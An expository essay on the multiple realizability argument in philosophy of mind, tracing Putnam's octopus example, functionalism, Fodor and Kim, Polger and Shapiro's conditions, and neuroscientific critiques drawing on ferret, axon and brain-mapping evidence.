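# Multiple realizability and the comparison of animal brains: the arguments and their critics

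## What is multiple realizability, and why do animal brains matter to it?

Multiple realizability is the claim that different kinds of physical structure can produce the same kind of mental state or capacity. Memory is a common example. Humans form many of their memories with the help of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the forebrain, while honeybees rely on the mushroom bodies, paired lobes of the insect brain that look nothing like it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces the subject with this comparison and adds silicon memory implants as a future possibility. Philosophers call the physical structure or process that produces a mental state in a creature its realizer. Memory has at least two realizers if bees and humans share the capacity and if the hippocampus and the mushroom bodies differ in a way that affects how each produces it.

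The claim entered philosophy in the 1960s as an objection to one theory of the mind, and within a decade or so most philosophers of mind had given up that theory because of it. Its supporters cited animals from the start, but mostly just listed them. Close scrutiny of the neuroscience behind the supposed examples began only around 1999.

### Water, pain and the octopus

The theory under attack was the identity theory, which dates from the 1950s. It holds that each kind of mental state is one and the same thing as a kind of brain state. Its defenders took their model from physics and chemistry: as Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, reported, they often likened their proposal to the identification of water with H2O. All water is H2O, and all H2O is water. Nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "water"; chemists had to find it out. In the same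 way, the theory goes, neuroscientists might find out that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry some pain signals. In this literature they stand in for whatever brain state neuroscience eventually picks out.)

Saying that a mental state is identical to a brain state is a stronger claim than saying that the two are correlated. If pain were only correlated with a certain brain state, one could still ask what pain is and why it occurs with that state, but neither question arises if pain is the brain state.

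The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the objection in a 1967 paper, later retitled *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He granted that the identity theory made sense but asked whether it was likely to be true. Its defenders have to name a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The brains of mammals and reptiles must be capable of that state, and so must the brains of molluscs, since octopuses are molluscs and, in Putnam's words, "certainly feel pain". The same applies to the brain of any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

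Putnam accepted that this was possible. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, yet Putnam thought the results were virtually identical as physical structures. Evolution might likewise arrive at the same physical basis for pain everywhere. (The eyes differ more than Putnam thought, since the light-sensitive cells of an octopus face the incoming light and those of a mammal face away from it.) But the identity theory covers every mental state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam's example was hunger. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but the physical state behind the hunger differs between them, the theory fails. Putnam judged it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists.

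The paper gives no anatomical evidence for that judgement. It does not compare an octopus brain with a mammal's, and it states the claim that octopuses feel pain in half a sentence. The judgement was a reasonable guess about what biologists would find.

### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets the argument out in a standard form:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
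2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. The second line is hard to reject, because identity allows no exceptions. If a mass of one kilogram is the same thing as a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing can have one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* illustrates the point with two people. Alexander's pains occur with C-fibre firing, and Madeleine's occur with "q-fibre" firing. Pain then occurs without C-fibre firing in Madeleine and without q-fibre firing in Alexander, so it can't be identical to either kind of firing.

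The argument therefore depends on the first premise. Most early critics accepted it and argued about what followed from it. Later critics questioned whether the examples were genuine.

The premise has a weaker and a stronger reading, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The stronger reading, multiple realization, is that one mental kind actually has two or more relevantly different realizers. The weaker, multiple realizability, is only that it could, whether or not it ever has. The possibility is enough to refute a strict identity theory: if Madeleine could exist, pain is not C-fibre firing, even if every sufferer so far has had C-fibres. Metaphysicians have therefore concentrated on possible cases, while philosophers closer to the brain sciences have concentrated on actual ones.

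### What functionalism puts in place of identity

If pain is not a kind of brain state, all the creatures that have it must have something else in common. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes, and that leads to distress, a wish for relief and nursing the damaged part. Whatever plays this role in a creature is that creature's pain. Similarly, a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it uses a spring, a cage or glue.

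Putnam made the idea more exact by borrowing from the theory of computation. He described a system using a table of its possible internal states and inputs. For each combination of state and input, the table gives the probability of every next state and output. For example, a system in state 13 that receives input 7 might have a 0.73 probability of producing output 32 and moving to state 3. The table specifies how the states relate to one another, to the senses and to behaviour, but not what they are made of, so a system of neurons or transistors could satisfy it. Putnam hypothesized that being capable of pain is having a certain kind of organization, described by such a table. This organization would include something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body and whose signals rank very low among the preferences.

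Putnam expected animals to share an organization of this kind because we call an animal thirsty only if it seeks out liquid and stops once it has drunk enough. Any animal we count as thirsty will therefore seem to have roughly the right organization, because we picked it out by its behavior. This makes functionalism look well suited to comparisons across species. But it also means, as critics later stressed, that some of the likeness between a thirsty mammal and a thirsty octopus comes from the looseness of the word "thirsty", which leaves open whether the two share anything a psychologist would want to study.

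The argument against identity does not by itself establish functionalism. Putnam later rejected functionalism and used the same argument against it, arguing in 1988 that systems in different computational states can be in the same mental state.

The argument also does not show that minds are anything over and above matter. Philosophers distinguish types from tokens, which are particular instances of a type. When two people believe that it is raining, there is one type of belief and there are two tokens, one in each head. The identity theory is a claim about types. Multiple realizability contradicts it but is compatible with the weaker view that every token, such as a particular pain in a particular animal, is a physical event. A philosopher can therefore hold that an octopus's pain and a human's pain are both wholly physical but are not the same type of physical event.

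### Does psychology need neuroscience?

Putnam argued against a theory about what mental states are, while his successors drew a conclusion about the sciences. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) gave three kinds of evidence for the first premise. First, a psychological function can develop in a different part of the brain after early injury. Right-handed people, for example, may develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. Second, distant lineages facing similar problems can evolve similar psychology without necessarily having similar physiology. Third, for any correspondence between a mental state and a physical state in an organism, engineers could probably build a machine that has the same psychology but lacks that correspondence.

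Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, then asked what it would take for psychology to reduce to neurology, and answered with an example from economics. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Suppose the law is true. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description covering all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and no law of physics is stated in terms of such a list. The economist's generalization is still real, and translating it into physics would lose it. Fodor thought psychology was related to neurology in the same way. If nervous systems reach the same psychological end by varied neural means, psychology has its own kinds and laws, and psychologists need not wait for neuroscience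 to supply them. Fodor said explicitly that this was a guess about how the world would turn out.

One reply is to keep the identities but limit each to one kind of creature. David Lewis made this reply in 1969, in a review of the book in which Putnam's paper first appeared. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Lewis compared the dispute to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" stop contradicting each other once "this week" is added to the first and "last week" to the second. Likewise, pain can be one physical state in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Premise 2 then doesn't refute the identities, because they don't require pain in general to be a single physical state.

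Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, developed this into a general position. Kim argued that for each type of physical structure, there is a physical state that occurs in creatures of that type exactly when a given mental state does. Psychology can therefore reduce to biology locally, one kind of creature at a time. One objection is that brains differ even within a species. Kim answered that one can always define the types more narrowly, and that neuroscientists evidently find members of a species similar enough to generalize about them.

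Kim compared pain in general to jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures, so we can't infer nephrite's properties from tests on jadeite. There is a science of each mineral but not of jade as such. If human pain and reptile pain rest on equally different mechanisms, confirming a law about pain in humans gives us no reason to expect it to hold in reptiles. For example, one possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. It holds in humans because of how their brains are wired, so it may not hold in a creature with different wiring. Instead of being a single science of all minds, psychology would split into a separate science for each kind of structure.

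Fodor and Kim thus started from the same premise and reached opposite conclusions. Fodor concluded that psychology is independent of neuroscience, and Kim that it is not even one science. Animals can help to decide between them, because a detailed psychological regularity that holds in two species with very different wiring would be surprising on Kim's view but expected on Fodor's. Neither paper reports looking for such a regularity.

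### Why living animals, and which ones

Much of the older literature relies on imagined cases, such as Martians with green slime for brains or robots that feel pain. These cases are weak evidence because whoever invents the Martian stipulates that it feels pain and that its insides are unlike ours, when the dispute is about whether both can be true of the same creature. A functionalist will find the Martian's pain conceivable, while an identity theorist will deny that it is pain. Since the Martian is imaginary, they can't settle the disagreement by examining it.

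With a crow or an octopus, by contrast, researchers can test what the animal does and separately record from its brain. The results may show that it is not a clean example of multiple realization, either because its capacity differs from the mammalian one or because the brains are alike in the relevant respects. A genuine case needs the same capacity and a relevant difference between the realizers. Philosophers disagree about how to judge both requirements, including how finely to describe the capacity and its realizers. If the animal examples kept failing, that would not prove multiple realization impossible, so the bare possibility of a Madeleine would still count against the strict identity theory. But it would remove the main reason for believing that the possibility is real. Artificial minds raise the same questions, but the evidence from animals is older and comes from systems that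 nobody designed to resemble humans.

Neurons are cells that signal to one another, mostly through junctions called synapses. A circuit is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a particular job, such as comparing when a sound reaches each ear. Two brains can match at one of these levels and differ at another. The same types of neuron may form different circuits, and similar circuits may sit in brain regions that look very different.

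Most of the argument about vertebrates concerns the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of cells in six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and their dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass made mostly of clusters of cells, does much of the work that the neocortex does in mammals. Reptiles have a cortex with three layers, although introductions to the topic sometimes say they have none. Octopuses have no pallium, and more than half of their neurons are in their arms.

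Two species can be alike because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor (homology) or because they evolved it separately (convergence). One organ can show both. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. The distinction matters to multiple realizability because two species that inherited a capacity may well have inherited the mechanism behind it too, in which case the capacity has the same realizer in both. If the capacity evolved separately, the mechanisms could differ, but they need not. Block and Fodor expected species that converged in psychology to differ in physiology, while Putnam used the octopus eye to argue that structure can converge too.

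The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 320 million years ago. It was a small, lizard-like land animal that already had a brain with a pallium, so the brains of crows and monkeys are two elaborations of one inherited plan. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses is much older, probably well over 550 million years, though estimates vary widely. It was probably a small worm-like creature, and biologists still dispute whether it had a brain. Any complex cognition that octopuses and mammals share almost certainly evolved separately in the two lineages, though both inherited nerve cells from that ancestor.

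## When do differences between brains count as different realizations?

Brains differ in many ways, even within a species. If every difference counted, each creature would have its own realization of pain, and the claim that pain has many realizers would be true but uninteresting. Putnam and Fodor relied largely on intuition about which differences are relevant. From 2000 onwards, several philosophers tried to specify exactly which differences count. Most of their examples were corkscrews, watches, eyes and wires, because people understand how those work far better than how brains produce minds.

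### Shapiro's dilemma

The American philosopher Lawrence Shapiro posed the problem as a dilemma in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). If two corkscrews differ only in colour, they pull corks in the same way, so they count as one realization of the corkscrew. A winged corkscrew, which has a pair of levers, does work differently from the hinged single-lever kind that waiters carry. But scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, so on Shapiro's argument these two corkscrews, which have different powers, belong to two kinds and are not two realizations of one kind.

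All corkscrews remove corks, but that is true by definition. Shapiro thought the same of eyes. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, quotes his view that once we have said eyes are for seeing, there is nothing left to say about them as a group. The category is still useful, because comparing different eyes helps to reveal which of their features matter for sight, but it supports no laws. This is close to Kim's complaint about jade.

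Rosenberg replied that realizers in living things will rarely keep working in the same way. Natural selection favours variants for their effects, whatever structures produce them, so different mechanisms for the same function accumulate over time. For example, biologists could say that all genes consist of DNA until they found viruses whose genes consist of RNA. If Rosenberg is right, relevant differences should be common. But this does not explain why things that work differently should form a kind, and Rosenberg thought Shapiro had no good answer to this either.

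Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, distinguishes kinds from other properties. Almost anything can be a property, even being five feet from the Eiffel Tower. A kind is a property that other properties reliably go with, so there is a good deal to discover about it. Two things with different mechanisms may still share many of these other properties, and only investigation can show whether they do. For instance, horseshoe crabs and mammals have very differently wired eyes, yet Weiskopf reports that both see the same illusory light and dark bands at the edges of a gradient, a similarity that the definition of an eye does not imply.

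Weiskopf also argues that a category can be a kind because scientists keep needing it to build successful models, even if few generalizations hold of all its members. For example, a short-term memory buffer can be a group of neurons that holds information for a few seconds by firing in a cycle, or a computer that does so by refreshing a pattern in its registers. Weiskopf doubts that there are many laws about memory buffers, but cognitive scientists use them to explain a great deal. This argument seems to describe the science correctly, but it does not answer Kim's worry about jade. To answer that worry, Weiskopf needs shared regularities like the one in the two eyes.

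### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Shapiro later took a less sweeping line with Thomas Polger, another philosopher who had defended the identity theory. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), allow that multiple realization happens and ask what it takes. Their starting point is the job that philosophers gave it, which was to stand in the way of identifying mental states with brain states. A difference that leaves the identification standing does not count. They arrive at four conditions for saying that two types of thing, A and B, are multiple realizers of some kind:

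1. One scientific classification puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another scientific classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate A from B in the second classification are among those that group them together in the first.
4. The difference between A and B is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of a single kind.

For a mental state, the first classification would normally come from psychology and the second from neuroscience.

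The third condition sounds paradoxical because it asks for a difference that is also a reason for grouping things together. A mechanical watch, for example, runs on a wound spring, and an escapement controls how fast the spring unwinds. A quartz watch runs on a battery, and a vibrating crystal controls its pace. The mechanisms differ, but each is what makes its watch keep time. A difference in the colour of corkscrew handles fails this condition because colour contributes nothing to pulling corks. Handle length does contribute, but two waiter's corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths fail the fourth condition because corkscrews of one type vary like that anyway. Two spring-driven watches, one slow and one fast, fail it for the same reason. An hourglass fails at the start because, according to Polger and Shapiro's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, it is not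 watch-like enough to be a realization of a watch at all.

Polger and Shapiro use this test to defend a weaker view than the identity theory Putnam attacked. They hold that some kinds of mental state are identical to kinds of brain state, and that others may well be multiply realized. A single exception, such as Putnam's hungry octopus, therefore cannot refute them. In a review of their book, Baysan objects that they change the terms of the debate by requiring functionalism to hold of every mental state but the identity theory only of some. The objection is fair as a point about labels, but it does not affect the four conditions, which someone could accept while disagreeing about how many cases satisfy them.

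### Two kinds of eye

Godman notes in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book* that Polger and Shapiro do accept one case of multiple realization from nature, that of mammals' camera eyes and insects' compound eyes. This case is useful for going through the conditions.

Biologists who study vision class camera eyes and compound eyes together as eyes because both form an image of the surroundings, which an earthworm's light-sensitive organs cannot do. Anatomists class them separately. A camera eye has one lens and a concave retina, whereas a compound eye has a convex retina and consists of many narrow tubes, each with its own lens. Each eye uses these structures to form its image, so the difference between them is relevant, unlike a difference in the colour of a handle. It is also much greater than the difference between two people's eyes, or between a person's and a cat's. The case therefore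 satisfies all four conditions.

An octopus has a camera eye, so by the same reasoning its eye and ours would probably count as one realization, much as Putnam supposed.

An eye is an organ, not a mental state, so the example does not yet show that mental states are multiply realized, as functionalists wanted. Godman also questions a test that works so well for watches and corkscrews but finds so little multiple realization in nature. Polger and Shapiro would say that multiple realization is rarer in nature, but a test designed around artefacts might also miss natural cases.

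### The rewired ferrets

In a better-known candidate for a different realization, neuroscientists redirected the developing visual pathway in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally becomes auditory cortex. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported in 2000 that the animals later responded to light as something seen, not heard. The ferrets seemed to see with their auditory cortex, which would make it a second realizer of sight.

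Polger and Shapiro reject the case on two grounds, which Levin (2016), in another review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, sets out most fully. First, the rewired ferrets were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. Polger and Shapiro argue that two groups with the same capacity should perform identically, so the case fails the first condition. Second, the rewired cortex had reorganized to resemble visual cortex, and the more it had done so, the closer the ferrets' eyesight was to normal. To the extent that the animals shared a capacity, they also shared its realizer. Any remaining difference was like the difference between a slow watch and a fast one.

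The argument from performance would count too many differences as differences in capacity. Godman points out that people vary in working memory and in eyesight, and psychologists do not conclude that each person has a different capacity. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Polger and Shapiro's treatment of compound and camera eyes. They count both as eyes, although a compound eye is less sharp and better at detecting movement. They could reply that "eye" is a broad category and that the ferret case concerns a more specific visual ability. But then the verdict depends on how specifically one describes the ability, and the conditions include no rule for choosing a description.

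The argument from reorganization is more convincing, because eyesight improves as the tissue comes to resemble normal visual cortex, as an identity theorist would predict. Levin cautions that if the resemblance lies in how the cells are organized, it may be more a resemblance in function than in physical make-up, and a functionalist could claim it as support.

Ferrets may also be a poor example, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in a discussion of *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro's companion post to the book. There has been no selection for ferrets to recover from such surgery, but there has been strong selection for keeping useful functions steady through ordinary growth. Aizawa's example is the reflex that moves the eyes to hold an image still while the head turns. As a child's head grows, the system behind the reflex has to change to keep it working. The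 same function with altered machinery is much more likely here than in the ferrets.

In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) accept the verdict on the ferrets but defend a case from owl monkeys. Researchers cut the nerve that serves the palm side of a monkey's first two fingers. The patch of cortex that had received its signals came to process touch from the backs of those fingers instead. Polger and Shapiro say that the patch took on a new function, so nothing stayed the same. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that touch on the backs of the fingers stayed the same and gained a second area of cortex. That is true, but the second area is next to the first, in the same touch region. Unless it processes the signals differently, it is more of the same realizer in another place.

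### Wires with the same resistance

The argument so far has turned on whether two creatures really share a capacity. Aizawa looked for cases where nobody could doubt the sameness, and found them in physics. The electrical resistance R of a wire is

R = ρl/A

where l is the wire's length, A is the area of its cross-section and ρ (rho) is the resistivity of the material, a measure of how strongly it opposes a current. A change in one quantity can offset a change in another. Take a copper wire 27 metres long and an aluminium wire 17 metres long, each with a cross-section of one square millimetre. The resistivity of copper is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and that of aluminium about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

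- Copper: R = (1.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 27) / 10⁻⁶ = 0.459 ohms
- Aluminium: R = (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 17) / 10⁻⁶ = 0.459 ohms

The wires differ in material and length, both of which affect resistance. Yet they have exactly the same resistance, so the match can't be a result of describing resistance loosely. Aizawa calls this multiple realization by compensatory differences and suggests that mental states may work the same way.

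Polger and Shapiro addressed the argument in a footnote, writing that such wires are not multiple realizers of resistance because they "are all resisters in the same way". Mallatt and Feinberg take them to mean that multiple realization needs a difference in quality and that these wires differ only in quantity. Every wire has a length, an area and a resistivity, and only the values change.

Mallatt and Feinberg object that large enough differences in quantity bring differences in quality. In their example, a crawling earthmover and a speeding bullet could involve the same force, since force equals mass times acceleration, but an engineer who builds earthmovers has little use for a gunsmith's skills. The example doesn't quite answer the argument they object to. The engineering differs in how one gets a large mass or a large acceleration, but mass and acceleration determine force in the same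 way in both cases.

### Fast nerves in squid and fish

Mallatt and Feinberg's example from animals is better. Squid and fish both flee from danger using nerve fibres, or axons, that carry signals unusually fast. A squid's giant axons trigger a jet of water, while a fish's Mauthner axons make its body bend sharply before it swims off. The speed V of a signal along an axon follows the proportion

V ∝ (1/Cm) × √(d / (4 × Rm × Ri))

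where d is the axon's diameter, Cm is the capacitance of its membrane (how much charge the membrane stores at a given voltage), Rm is the resistance of the membrane and Ri is the resistance of the fluid inside. The squid's axon is fast because it is wide, at 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The fish's is only 0.04 to 0.09 millimetres wide, but it has a coat of myelin, a fatty sheath formed by layers of membrane from other cells.

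The formula allows a rough comparison between widening an axon and wrapping it in membrane. Speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so an axon 1 millimetre wide would be five times as fast as a bare one of 0.04 millimetres. Wrapping an axon in membrane to a total of n layers divides Cm by about n and multiplies Rm by about n. These changes have opposite effects on speed, but the gain is larger than the loss, and speed rises by a factor of √n. Twenty-five layers would therefore make the narrower axon as fast as the wider one.

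The objection that the difference is only one of quantity applies to the two wires but not to the two axons. One formula with different values seems to cover both axons, but it describes a uniform fibre, and the fish's myelinated axon is not uniform. Its sheath has gaps, and the axon renews the signal only there, so the signal in effect jumps from one gap to the next. A squid's giant axon renews the signal continuously along its membrane. Widening an axon would not turn one arrangement into the other, because the fish's axon has an extra component, supplied by other cells, and passes the signal along in a different way.

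The axons also meet the four conditions fairly well. Both kinds conduct signals fast, physiologists class myelinated and unmyelinated axons separately, width makes one kind fast and the sheath makes the other fast, and two squid do not differ in this way. They meet the first condition least clearly, since "fast" covers a range of speeds. Mallatt and Feinberg also acknowledge that the example concerns a signal behind a behaviour, not a mental state.

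In reply to Aizawa's remarks about the eye-stabilizing reflex, Polger and Shapiro gave a different answer to compensatory cases in general. They doubted that anyone had ever thought such variation blocks reduction, as multiple realization is supposed to do. The example of the wires supports their view. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate the resistance of a copper or an aluminium wire from its material and dimensions, so nobody needs a separate science of resistance. There is no such formula for money, Fodor's example. The axons are an intermediate case, since the same biophysics explains both, but only after a physiologist has added the sheath and its gaps to the model.

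Weiskopf cites simulations by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) of a three-neuron circuit that drives a digestive rhythm in lobsters. They varied the connections between the neurons and found more than 450,000 versions that produced a suitable rhythm. Aizawa could count these as hundreds of thousands of realizations, while Polger and Shapiro would presumably count most of them as one circuit with different settings.

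### Aizawa and Gillett's rival account

This disagreement rests on different ideas of what realization is. Aizawa and Carl Gillett base their definition on how scientists explain a whole by its parts. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa 2022) summarizes it. Properties of a thing's parts realize a property G of the whole if, under given conditions, they together give the whole the powers that make it an instance of G, and not vice versa. G is multiply realized if two different sets of properties at the same scientific level, such as biochemistry, each realize it.

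Their simplest example is from chemistry. Neither end of a hydrogen molecule is more negative than the other, because its two atoms attract electrons equally strongly. The same is true of an oxygen molecule. But oxygen atoms attract electrons more strongly than hydrogen atoms do, so this one property has two realizers.

The two accounts differ on whether a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are different realizations. Polger and Shapiro treat the difference in metal as ordinary variation within a type of corkscrew. Gillett counts two realizations, because the steel atoms and the aluminium atoms make their corkscrews rigid through different properties. Gillett does not count every difference, though. Two aluminium corkscrews would still be one realization if one of them contained a trace element that tinted it yellow without affecting the metal's structure.

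Aizawa and Gillett's main psychological example is human colour vision. The light-absorbing protein in red-sensitive cones comes in slightly different versions. Some men have serine at position 180 in its chain of amino acids and others have alanine, and the two versions absorb light best at somewhat different wavelengths. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, in which people identify numerals on coloured plates, and so count as having normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that normal colour vision has at least two realizers in humans alone.

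Polger and Shapiro reply that these are individual differences among people with normal colour vision, so the case fails their fourth condition. A more sensitive test, in which people match colours, does detect differences between people with different versions. Aizawa responds with the example of transducin, a protein that acts at the next step, after the cone has absorbed the light. Mutations in transducin probably change how it works, but Aizawa argues that they should not affect colour discrimination, because the cone has already responded selectively to wavelength. If so, even the finest colour discriminations have more than one biochemical realizer.

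Polger and Shapiro also object, more broadly, that this makes multiple realization trivially common. It would be odd, they say, if tiny differences between potassium atoms made psychology independent of neuroscience. Aizawa agrees that such differences would not make it independent, because every claim of multiple realization applies to a particular level, and variety among molecules does not imply variety among neurons or circuits. Aizawa adds that multiple realization could be common and still matter, just as sexual reproduction is widespread and biologists still work hard to explain it.

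This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it also concedes most of what an identity theorist needs. A sensible identity theorist would identify colour vision with something about the activity of cells, which the variant proteins may not affect. Nobody proposed that colour vision is identical to having serine at position 180. Multiple realization of Aizawa and Gillett's sort rules out identities at one level but leaves them open at higher levels. Polger and Shapiro suggested in their exchange with Aizawa that the dispute might be partly verbal.

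The importance of the animal cases depends heavily on which account we use. By Aizawa and Gillett's standard, two men with normal eyesight may already be an example of multiple realization, so comparing crows with monkeys would add little. The comparison is informative under Polger and Shapiro's stricter test, which requires the brains to work differently in a way that goes beyond the variation within one kind. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* combines this test with the idea that wholes are realized by their parts, and argues that even then multiple realization is more common in living things than Polger and Shapiro suggest.

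## Does the argument describe minds coarsely and brains finely?

Putnam compared mental states across species under everyday names such as "hunger", but he assumed that brains as different as a mammal's and an octopus's would be in different physical states. The American philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale thought that this uneven comparison explained much of the appeal of the argument for multiple realizability. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), they argued against it partly from how neuroscientists map brains and partly from the level of detail, or grain, at which philosophers describe minds and brains. Their main target was Fodor's conclusion that psychologists can do without neuroscience. They limited their case to animals, setting aside Martians and machines.

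### How neuroscientists map brains

Putnam never specified what he meant by a physical-chemical state of the brain. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) call the notion "something of a philosopher's fiction". They replace it with one closer to what neuroscientists use, which is activity in a particular part of the brain or group of parts. Whether two animals can be in the same brain state then depends on whether they have the same parts. Brains have no marked borders, so someone has to decide where one part ends and the next begins.

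The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published the best-known map of the cortex in 1909. He drew borders where the types of cell or the thickness of the layers changed, which gave 47 areas in humans. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave areas he took to be homologous the same number in every species. His criteria were anatomical, but he wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function.

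Later maps use function more directly. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen distinguished 32 areas in the visual cortex of the macaque monkey. Only a minority could be identified by the appearance of the tissue alone. How each area maps the visual field helped with about half, and the connections between areas helped with nearly all. Bechtel and Mundale count both as functional criteria, because connections determine where information goes and the mapping preserves spatial relations in the scene. The goal of studying the monkeys was to understand human vision.

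Bechtel and Mundale conclude that biologists are unlikely to find one psychological function with different realizers in different animals. If researchers use functions to decide what counts as an area, and apply one scheme of areas to many species, they leave little room for such a discovery. The practice has also been successful. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin drew on experiments with brain-damaged monkeys to separate a visual pathway that identifies objects from one that locates them, and researchers later found similar pathways in humans. Similarly, brain imaging researchers usually fit many people's scans to a standard brain and average them, which would show little if each brain did the task in its own way.

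These successes are good evidence against the extreme view that realizers vary almost without limit, even from one person to the next, but weaker evidence against multiple realization itself. Aizawa, in *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, points out that a function could depend on the same region in everyone while the neurons in that region are organized in many different ways. The argument also risks circularity, because to the extent that researchers define an area by its function, finding the same function in the same area is not a discovery.

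### What close relatives can show

Sungsu Kim (not Jaegwon Kim, who compared pain to jade) objected in *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002) that Bechtel and Mundale had used the wrong sort of evidence. Kim argued that homologous traits, which are inherited from a common ancestor, are irrelevant and that only traits that evolved independently can count for or against multiple realizability. Macaques and humans have similar visual systems because both inherited theirs from an ancestor that lived perhaps 25 to 30 million years ago. We would expect that similarity whether or not other designs could have worked.

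Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004. According to Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, Couch replied that inherited and independently evolved traits are both relevant. He seems to be half right. Similarity between close relatives is weak evidence against multiple realization, for Kim's reason, but a difference between them would be good evidence for it, because it would show that a different mechanism can come to perform the same function even in lineages that started with the same brain.

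Couch also gave a more general defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Anyone who alleges multiple realization has to show both that the physical states differ in type and that the functions are identical, and a critic can dispute whichever claim is weaker. Bechtel and Mundale dispute that the physical states differ in the case of brain areas, while Couch disputes that the functions are identical in the case of octopus and primate eyes. The two kinds of eye have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds.

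Couch is right that similar functions are not identical. But, as Godman's objection about the ferrets showed, a difference in performance need not mean a different capacity. A critic who can switch between the two lines of attack also needs to say in advance what would count as a genuine case of multiple realizability, because otherwise no evidence could establish one.

### One function in different areas

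Carrie Figdor denies that neuroscientists assume what Bechtel and Mundale attribute to them. In her view, they assume that species share ancestors, but they test whether two particular areas are homologous and whether homologous areas do the same work. The second hypothesis sometimes fails. In macaques, the visual area V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and the area V3A is not, whereas in humans V3A is the sensitive one. Roger Tootell and colleagues, who reported the human results in 1997, had matched the areas across species by how they lay out the visual field. An anonymous reviewer, struck by the reversal, suggested swapping the two names in humans, but the researchers declined. If they had agreed, the motion-sensitive area would have been labeled "V3" in both species, and the map would not have shown the difference.

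The reversal counts against the assumption that homologous areas have the same functions. It is less clearly a case of multiple realization, because the same kind of circuit might detect motion in both species but be located in a different area in each.

Figdor's more general evidence concerns what biologists call degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In 2002 Cathy Price and Karl Friston compared brain scans of healthy people and patients with brain damage doing the same tasks, such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy people, but they performed at normal levels, using entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

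Polger and Shapiro dismissed the rewired ferrets partly because the animals saw less well than normal ferrets, but that objection does not apply to patients who perform normally. These patients might, however, have used a different strategy. People can read a word aloud by recognizing it or by sounding out its letters, and the two strategies may well use different brain areas. Figdor therefore suggests a cautious rule that a case counts as multiple realization only if different structures carry out the same strategy, or the same step in a strategy. Scans that show which areas are active do not settle whether a case meets this rule.

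Figdor also questions the evidence from imaging. Averaged scans can omit areas that were clearly active in individuals. Researchers also often subtract the activity in a simple task from that in a more complex one, assuming that the added step leaves the rest of the processing unchanged. Janine Jennings and colleagues tested this assumption in 1997 by asking people to judge whether words named living things and to answer silently, with a mouse click or aloud. One region in the left frontal lobe was active in the judgement every time, but activity in other areas depended on how people answered, so the result partly supports each side.

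If Figdor is right that degeneracy is a live hypothesis in neuroscience, Bechtel and Mundale were right that neuroscience is useful to psychologists but wrong to treat this as evidence against multiple realization. Researchers need to study brains to find out whether one function has several realizers.

### Hunger at two grains

Bechtel and Mundale's objection about grain is meant to explain why multiple realizability looked plausible. Psychologists ignore many differences when they call two animals hungry, and neuroscientists do the same when they identify the same area in two brains. Bechtel and Mundale argue that philosophers ignored the differences between minds but insisted on the differences between brains. Once both descriptions have the same grain, they write, "the plausibility of multiple realizability evaporates".

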